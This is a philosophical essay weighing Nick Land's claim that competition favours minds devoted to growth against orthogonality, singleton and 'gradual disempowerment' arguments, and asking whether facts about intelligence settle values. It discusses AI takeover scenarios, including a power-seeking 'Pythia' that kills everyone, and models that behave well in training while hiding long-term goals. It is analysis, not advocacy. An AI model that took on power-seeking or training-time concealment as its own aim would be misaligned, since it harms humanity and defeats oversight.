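In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, the pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace defends a much weaker version of Land's argument. Lumpenspace concedes that weird minds are possible and that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it, but denies that we should expect a self-improving intelligence to stay devoted to some simple goal it happened to pick up in training.

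The main reason to think competition would leave only the goal of growth is that keeping any other goal is a handicap. A paperclip maximiser has to keep the idea of a paperclip meaningful while its understanding of physics changes radically, and it has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. Meanwhile it has to hold off rivals that pursue power directly and don't have to do either. lumpenspace calls this handicap an "alignment tax" and thinks it could be enough to make the maximiser lose a ruthless race.

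The saver can defer much of this tax by storing its goal and working out what counts as a paperclip only when it is ready to make some. lumpenspace answers that competition also tests whether a mind's motives hold up when it meets things it never anticipated. That may be so, but the post doesn't estimate the size of the tax. lumpenspace and Shulman disagree about that size, and nobody has measured it. If it is Shulman's trillionth, it won't matter before the stars run out, but if it is a tenth of a percentage point a period, it could be decisive.

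lumpenspace also appeals to human history. Our ancestors wanted status and wanted to see the next valley, and once those wants were attached to general intelligence they led to category theory, rockets and "people ruining their lives over chess". This does suggest that intelligence can transform the goals it starts with. But someone who ruins his life over chess has not moved towards maximising his own growth, and an orthogonalist could use him as an example.

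In the comments on the post, one critic said that even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is about what someone could design if there were no competitors, and that nobody had denied that competition favours some goals over others. He was right about what the thesis claims, but lumpenspace fairly criticises people who use it as a forecast.

Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI have always said it is hard to keep a goal intact through self-improvement, which is why they expect attempts to build a friendly machine to fail. lumpenspace asked why the difficulty should disappear when the goal is a bad one. This is a good objection to the idea of a machine making literal paperclips for ever, but a machine that drifts from paperclips to some other pointless goal is no safer for us.

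lumpenspace had also found it hard to believe in a machine clever enough to defeat everyone but unable to notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that the machine would notice and wouldn't care. He knew that his own values were an accident of evolution, and he still had them. The argument from competition doesn't need this step anyway, since a mind can lose a race whatever it thinks about where its goals came from.

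lumpenspace describes intelligence as fitness in every environment, whereas a claw is fitness in only one. The most interesting objection came from a commenter, who replied that ants have done extremely well without much intelligence, and that software can reproduce with very few resources and copy useful features from competing programs. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might then beat a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace said that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The United States still has imported fire ants after trying for about twenty years, from the late 1950s, to eradicate them, so we may not be as good at this as lumpenspace thinks.

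Even if growth always wins, it needn't be growth in intelligence, though Land tends to treat the two as the same. Two systems whose only goal was to become more intelligent could also make very different universes, because, as another commenter observed, there is no end of mathematics to explore and there are many ways to be a mind.

Selection also begins long before any race between superintelligences, because developers train AI systems by reinforcing some behaviour and discouraging the rest. Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, proposes that we should expect AIs to have whatever motivations lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Several different motivations fit this description. A model might be motivated by the reward itself, have a collection of habits that suit particular situations, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and behave well in training to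 further it. All three models can behave in the same way during training. So can the saver and the grower, which means that selection based only on behaviour can't distinguish them until the saver starts to spend.

### One winner

An agent that saved its resources until it became a singleton would no longer need to save and could use them as it liked. lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection to the post, but thinks a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully imagine, all of which take intelligence.

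They do, but a singleton can think a great deal about security and still want it for the sake of paperclips. The pressure would support Land's argument only if it were so great that the singleton could spare nothing for its goal, or so constant that it eroded the goal. It is hard to see why the pressure would be that great with no rivals left.

In the comments, lumpenspace argued that Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire each dominated the world they knew, yet none escaped selection. They stagnated or broke up, and competition resumed among the pieces. But each empire had rivals beyond its borders, and each passed from rulers who died to successors who wanted other things. A machine that controlled everything within reach, didn't die and could copy its goals accurately would have neither weakness. Another commenter noted that the largest organisations have tended to control a growing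 share of the world's resources, which may mean that a singleton is easier to achieve than lumpenspace supposes.

A reader who commented on an early draft thought the answer depended entirely on whether a singleton could keep its goal stable. As an engineer, she expected this to be impossible for some goals, such as aesthetic ones, which might contain hidden contradictions, but she thought someone could build a narrow, simple goal permanently into a chip. If she is right, narrow, simple goals are the most likely to last after a singleton wins, and the goal of making paperclips would have a better chance than that of human happiness.

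Jessica Taylor found support for a singleton in Land's own theory of government, meta-neocameralism, which extended Yarvin's proposal to run states like companies. Land treated every government as an experiment. Successful governments learn from failures as a firm does, while unsuccessful ones collapse and others learn from them. Taylor argued that a state which learned well enough could run the experiments internally, anticipating which arrangements would fail and dropping them before they did. Nobody would then gain by leaving, because a breakaway state would discover nothing that the original couldn't, and it would lose the advantages of size. If Land's theory correctly describes how governments succeed, such a state seems possible.

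A third possibility is that the theory is right but no state can ever learn well enough to make competition unnecessary. Taylor herself warned that it is easy to declare victory too early. Still, she has found a real tension in Land's position, since he says that selection has no limits but also admires institutions for doing what selection does with less waste.

Her singleton wouldn't necessarily preserve anyone's values, though. It stays in power by imitating what competition would have done. If competition would have eliminated poetry, a perfect imitation would eliminate it too, without a war. To protect poetry, the singleton would have to use its freedom from rivals to ignore some of the imitation's results.

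### Pythia as a catastrophe

Some people accept much of Land's forecast and want to prevent it. One of them, an AI-safety writer who posts as plex, has written an essay on Pythia, Land's name for an intelligence that escapes imposed goals. The essay describes Pythia as a pure power-seeker that values only its own growth. Like Land, plex thinks that agents which put less than their full effort into gaining power will lose to agents that put in all of it. In plex's account, this would kill everyone on Earth, and a sphere of darkness would then spread outwards at nearly the speed of light.

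plex doesn't think victory would end the danger. Even a singleton has parts, and some of the parts may behave like agents with aims of their own. The competition could then continue inside it.

But plex also thinks other outcomes could be metastable, meaning that they would last unless something disturbed them enough, even though a more stable arrangement is possible. Diamonds, for example, last for billions of years at ordinary pressures, although graphite is more stable. A superintelligence with good values might similarly last by checking itself for drift and restoring an earlier version whenever it found any. If its chance of losing its values was one in a trillion each year, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of losing them over 10 billion years.

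The essay is less convincing when it claims that any flaw in a plan for controlling AI will let Pythia emerge. Like Land, plex assumes that an agent with other goals must hold something back, but the saver doesn't. Still, plex's practical conclusion is more cautious than that claim. Someone who thinks small flaws in a machine's goals could grow over millions of years has good reason to want more than a machine that behaves well in tests.

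### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that competition could also push human beings aside without any machine wanting power. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Dissatisfied people can strike, shop elsewhere, vote or rebel.

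If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, people would lose influence over both the economy and government, and each loss would reinforce the other. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, and those laws would make it harder for people to regain control.

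Kulveit and colleagues therefore reach something like Land's future without his theory of minds. No AI in their account has growth as its final goal. Selection acts on firms and states, and it favours those that rely less on people, much as it favours the farmers without filters in "Meditations on Moloch". The saver's strategy is hard to apply here, because a society isn't one patient agent. If people gave up their influence to compete, they might have no way to get it back when they wanted to use what they had gained.

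The weak point is the assumption that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work. Pensioners do little paid work, and many rich countries treat them fairly well. But pensioners vote, and votes have the most influence when a government has to respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as inevitable. They want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and governments to strengthen that influence before it becomes hard to recover.

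### What to look for

lumpenspace lists some findings that would count against the post. AI systems might keep the literal goals of their training through major changes in how they understand the world. Systems able to modify themselves might protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general interest in having more options. Narrow, rigid agents might regularly beat agents that sought intelligence. Reflection might leave people's and machines' more parochial goals alone. A singleton might also fix a simple goal in place before competition had time to act, though by then it would be too late for the information to be useful.

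People on Land's side rarely say what would change their minds, and it is commendable when one does. But a contest between rigid agents and intelligence-seeking ones leaves out the saver, which is flexible about everything except what it will do at the end. Researchers could test savers in a simulated economy by having them compete with growers through thousands of rounds of copying and redesign, then announcing that the competition was over. The result would favour Land if the savers had fallen behind before the announcement or forgotten what they were saving for, and Shulman if they had kept up and then spent as planned. The researchers could find out where the result changes by varying the length of the competition, the resources needed to check copies and the advantage of attack over defence. They would still have to work out which settings resemble the real world.

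Evidence about gradual disempowerment can appear before superintelligence does. If governments came to depend on automated companies for most of their revenue but still accepted election defeats, that would count against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The argument would gain support if wages, public services and voters' influence all shrank together as machines took over the work, even though every machine kept following its instructions.

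## Whether facts about intelligence can settle what is good

Even if Land is right about what will happen, he still has to explain why it would be good. People can believe the same forecast and feel differently about it, as a farmer and a family on holiday might about rain. For example, plex accepts much of Land's forecast about Pythia but hopes to prevent it from coming true.

### The missing premise

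The gap that Hume saw between "is" and "ought" is easy to miss in everyday reasoning. Suppose someone argues:

1. This mushroom is poisonous.
2. Therefore you ought not to eat it.

Facts determine what we ought to do only in combination with some value. The argument "this will kill you, so you ought not to eat it" sounds fine because nearly everyone silently adds that you ought not to eat things that will kill you. A biologist can establish that something will kill you, but no amount of biology will establish the premise we add.

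Logicians have found odd exceptions to the rule that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. "It is raining" implies that either it is raining or you ought to give me your car. But knowing that it is raining doesn't let us conclude anything about whether you ought to give me your car.

Now take the argument from competition:

1. Minds that serve their own growth will outlast all the others.
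2. Therefore it is good that they will.

The second statement follows from the first only if we add that whatever lasts is good. By that standard, it would be good if a virus outlasted everyone it infected. Verdon and bayeslord need a similar premise to get from thermodynamics to what people should do.

Hume's point doesn't rule out predictions about what machines will want. "Every superintelligence will seek resources" is a factual claim, and so is the orthogonality thesis.

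### What Le thinks both schools missed

Vincent Le, who defended Land against Negarestani, thinks philosophers of AI have relied too heavily on the distinction between facts and values. In "Artificial Will", a chapter in Urbanomic's *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, he argues that orthogonalists and neorationalists both accept the distinction despite their other differences. He says both refuse to look for goals that belong to intelligence itself because they think this would mean deriving values from facts.

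Le is right that Negarestani insists on the difference between causes and reasons. But Negarestani uses it to argue that reasons can overturn our goals, whereas Hume thought that no final goal is contrary to reason. Le's explanation fits Bostrom less well, because Bostrom does look for shared goals in his account of instrumental convergence, and he could call them instrumental without any view about "is" and "ought".

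Le's alternative comes from notebooks that Friedrich Nietzsche filled in the 1880s, which others published after his death as *The Will to Power*. By "power" Le means better thinking, creativity and the acquisition of resources, which are much the same as the Omohundro drives. Le, in *What AI Wants*, gives an argument that we can set out like this:

1. An agent needs power to achieve any goal.
2. So all agents have to pursue power, whatever else they want.
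3. If an agent has to pursue something whatever else it wants, then that is what it really wants.
4. So power is the real goal of every agent, and its other goals are means to power.
5. A sufficiently advanced machine would recognise this and pursue power for its own sake.

The first two steps are close to instrumental convergence. They need some qualification, since a monk who wants to keep a vow of poverty has to avoid some kinds of power. The third step matters most, and Negarestani directs his remark about needing oxygen to write at it.

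We can test the third step with an example from Pollack, who says that if he wants to drive to Akron he has to get a car. Suppose a woman orders a car to visit her sister there. We can find out what she really wants by offering her the car and the visit separately. She may well cancel the order if her sister offers to move next door, and she will refuse a better car that can't leave the garage.

The same test works for machines. A paperclip maximiser would let someone else make the paperclips if that produced just as many. It would refuse unlimited resources if it had to promise never to let anyone turn them into paperclips. A machine whose final goal was power would make the opposite choices. Since Le's first two steps are true of both machines, they can't show that every advanced machine would have power as its final goal.

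Land makes the same move when he says that what we really want is Pythia. In his text for Triple Ampersand, Negarestani points out that Land is alluding to what the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk called roundabout production. Suppose a fisherman who catches 4 fish a day by hand spends ten days making a net that catches 20 a day. He will have caught nothing by the tenth day, but by the thirteenth he will have 60 fish instead of 52. He might do better still by building a boat. But making equipment is worthwhile only because he eventually catches fish, and if he went on improving it forever he would starve. Negarestani says that Land treats this detour as the goal.

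### Whose power

Le's argument also moves from an agent's own power to power in general. Needing a car gives me a reason to want one for myself, but not a reason to want you to have one. Yet Le says a higher kind of being would sacrifice itself if something more inventive could come of it. He quotes Nietzsche asking how we could sacrifice the development of mankind to help a higher species come into existence.

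To support this, Le draws on the psychoanalysts Lou Salomé and Sabina Spielrein. Both observed that making something new can destroy its maker, as when two cells fuse and neither survives as it was. Spielrein distinguished a static drive, which protects the individual as it is, from a dynamic drive towards change. Le thinks a machine would protect its programmed purpose out of something like the static drive and expand its abilities out of something like the dynamic drive, which he considers more basic.

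These examples don't support such a general conclusion. Fusing cells don't want anything. A mother who risks her life for her child wants that child to live, and would not usually do the same for a stranger just because he was more powerful than her. If all agents really wanted power above everything, human beings would have reason to compete with a more powerful successor rather than welcome it.

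Le is more cautious elsewhere. *Dr Vincent Le*, a profile on the ADM+S research centre's website, summarises his doctoral thesis as suggesting that a machine "might" reject the goals people gave it and pursue power as an end in itself. Bostrom can agree, because his orthogonality thesis allows for such a machine.

In his thesis *Artificial Will*, Le (2024) accuses Bostrom and Negarestani of modelling machines on human capacities, values and ends. This is a useful warning to anyone who assumes people will be able to choose a machine's goals. But Le himself models machines on lovers, mothers and psychoanalytic patients, so the charge applies to him too.

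### Values from the requirements of agency

Many other philosophers have tried to derive a value from what agents need or do, an approach called constitutivism. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, associates it mainly with Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, and further back with Kant and Aristotle. According to *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, the constitutivist first identifies an aim that every action has, then works out from that aim what agents have reason to do. In chess, for example, someone who moves the pieces without any interest in checkmate is not really playing, so anyone who is playing has a reason to look for checkmate.

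The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave an argument of this general kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and it begins almost exactly where Le's does. Roughly:

1. I act for purposes that I consider worth achieving.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. My only basis for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
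5. So I must grant the same right to every other agent.

Korsgaard similarly argues, following Kant, that anyone who values anything must value the capacity for rational choice, in other people as well as in herself. Le and Gewirth both start from the fact that every agent needs certain means, but Le concludes that agents want power above all, while Gewirth concludes that they must respect one another. Their different conclusions suggest that both arguments depend on something besides what agents need.

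Gewirth's third step has the same fault as Le's. A burglar needs darkness, but he has no right to it. Gewirth would reply that the burglar could give up burglary, whereas nobody can give up having purposes. That makes the need more serious, but it doesn't make it a right. The fifth step relies on the third, because if I merely want my freedom, I can be consistent without caring about yours.

The closest academic view to Le's is in Katsafanas's *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), which also builds on Nietzsche and treats power as an aim of action. Katsafanas uses "power" differently from Le, though, to mean roughly the aim of meeting resistance and overcoming it, like a climber who prefers the harder route. He says constitutivists need an account of action that assumes little enough to be plausible but enough to tell us what to do.

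Le has trouble doing both. If "power" means whatever helps an agent achieve its goal, every agent wants some, but this gives no new guidance. If it means endless growth, the guidance is clear, but many agents don't want endless growth. *Normativity and the Will to Power* raises a further question about Katsafanas's view that also applies to Le's: even if all actions did have such an aim, what would follow about what we ought to do?

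### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006) makes the best-known objection to constitutivism in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim constitutivists consider essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that it isn't really an agent, it can ask why it should want to be one.

A paperclip maximiser could reply to Le that if a real will aims at power, then it doesn't have a real will, only something similar that makes paperclips. It could reply similarly to a neorationalist who told it that a real reasoner would question its goals. Defining "will" or "reason" to exclude the machine doesn't give it a motive to change.

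Constitutivists often reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can choose to stop being an agent. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. Land argues in the same way that we can't even agree to think about the will-to-think without already deciding in its favour. But if someone forced me to play chess, that would not give me a reason to care about winning.

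Other philosophers defend constitutivism differently. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that people have greatly overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstand where agency's norms get their authority. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right in principle, since a father has reasons to feed his children whether or not he had any reason to become one.

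But this helps only if being an agent requires having that aim. Agents have to use means to their ends, and a paperclip maximiser would do this better than anyone, but they don't have to value the means more than the ends. Agency therefore seems to require too little to tell us whether it would be good for another kind of mind to replace us. To settle that, people have to state a value openly and defend it.

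### No judge above intelligence

In "Intelligence and the Good", Land says that greater intelligence is good in itself, a claim he doesn't need to infer from who wins. But he often writes as though victory were a justification, and his critics usually accuse him of treating it as one. His best reply would be to rely on the value he states and drop the appeal to selection.

He could support it by comparing humans with mice. Most of us think a human life matters more than a mouse's, and one common reason is that humans understand much more. If understanding makes a life matter more, there is no obvious reason for the scale to end with us.

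This is a serious argument, but few people apply it to other humans. Hardly anyone thinks a brilliant surgeon's life is worth more than her less intelligent brother's. Perhaps all beings above some threshold of intelligence matter equally, in which case a superintelligence would matter only as much as we do. Or perhaps beings matter because they can suffer and enjoy things, which a very intelligent machine might not be able to do.

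A defender of Land could add that intelligence is the only process we know of that creates new things to value, whereas a universe full of paperclips would create nothing more. That is a good reason to prefer his future to the paperclips. But if intelligence is valuable for what it creates, someone still has to judge whether those creations are good. If we trust nothing more than intelligence, the most intelligent mind will be the judge, so a successor will judge its own creations.

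### Reasons that anyone could question

Negarestani wouldn't let anyone judge their own case. He would recognise a successor's authority only if others could question its decisions and have them corrected. He expects a follower of Land to object that this makes the future a slave of the present. He replies that a successor need not obey our norms; he asks only that power "remain intelligible enough to be corrected".

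This is a good answer to the charge. In an essay for e-flux, Negarestani presents artificial general intelligence as part of thought's effort to determine itself. He could therefore welcome a successor that had given up nearly everything we believe, if it did so for good reasons.

It would be hard to check whether a superintelligence had worked out what is good. A four-year-old can't follow a surgeon's reasons, but her parents can trust the surgeon because other surgeons can follow them. If no human could follow a superintelligence's reasons, we would have to rely on other superintelligences to question it, and they might share its mistakes. Two rational beings might also agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the universe should contain people.

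The shmagent raises a further problem, because a machine could refuse to give reasons. Negarestani can reply that he is offering a standard for judging the machine, not claiming that the machine will meet it. A machine that refuses to give reasons has not justified what it did, just as a murderer who won't discuss his crime has not justified it.

### What people would want on reflection

Orthogonalists can't use the orthogonality thesis to determine which goals are good, so they need a separate standard. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Under this standard, our present values could be mistaken. For example, someone who approved of slavery only because he believed false things about the enslaved might reject it once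 he learned the truth.

Land's followers would say that this still favours human values merely because humans happen to hold them. The best reply is that human values don't have to be about humans. People care about whales, and on reflection they might want to be succeeded by minds very unlike their own. Everyone who judges a possible future, including Land, also has to start from some values. Yudkowsky is trying to say what people mean, or ought to mean, when they ask whether a future would be good, and he doesn't expect his answer to persuade a paperclip maximiser.

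But what people would want on reflection is itself a fact, and we still need a reason to think it would be good for them to get it. Predicting their wishes more accurately would not give us that reason.

There may also be no single answer to predict. Taylor's gold collector could have come to want either mass or weight, and people's considered wishes might similarly depend on what they happened to learn first. If half of humanity ended up wanting a successor and the other half didn't, we could not use the standard to decide whether to build one.

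### The people who are already here

Pollack takes the simpler position that he is "with the monkeys", whether or not nature contains any higher purpose. People who object on behalf of those now alive are often told that they are selfish or prejudiced in favour of their own species, and that we would not exist if our distant ancestors had thought like this.

Their best reply is that they don't have to claim humans are better than machines. A large family might make much better use of your house than you do, but that doesn't entitle them to throw you out. Similarly, a successor could be superior to us in every respect and still have no right to kill us or take what we need to live. Its designers would also have no right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf without asking.

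Our ancestors evolved into us by having children, which did not require them to accept their own destruction. Natural selection killed many of them, and they were not wrong to try to survive.

This is the most convincing objection to the future Land describes, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what is ultimately valuable. But it applies only to harming people who already exist. Humans could gradually choose to stop having children and leave the world to machines without anyone being killed or robbed. Someone who thought this would be a tragedy would need a different objection.

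### The same forecast, different verdicts

Suppose everyone agreed on exactly what was going to happen. The standards would still give different verdicts.

| Future | Land | Negarestani | What people would want on reflection | People now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone and spend all they have on becoming more intelligent | Good | Bad, if nobody can question them | Almost certainly bad | Bad |
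| People choose to have no more children and leave the world to machines that correct one another's reasoning | Good, if the machines keep becoming more intelligent | Probably good | Depends on what people would want | Little objection |
| A machine that nobody can overrule keeps people safe and happy forever | Bad | Bad | Good, if people would endorse it | Good, if they agree to it |

Land and Negarestani both reject the third future, Land because intelligence has stopped growing and Negarestani because the people can't question the machine. They would disagree again if the machine let people overrule it but still prevented intelligence from growing.

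Facts about intelligence can still change these verdicts. If we learned that the machines in the second future felt nothing, many people who had been content with that future would change their minds, though their values would stay the same. They already cared whether anyone would be there to enjoy the world, and they would have learned that nobody would.

An outcome can be bad even if it is unavoidable, as most people think their own deaths will be. Land could object that judging a future nobody can prevent is pointless, and he would be right that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But people who think his future would be bad have a strong reason to check whether it really is unavoidable, a claim that those who look forward to it may accept too quickly.
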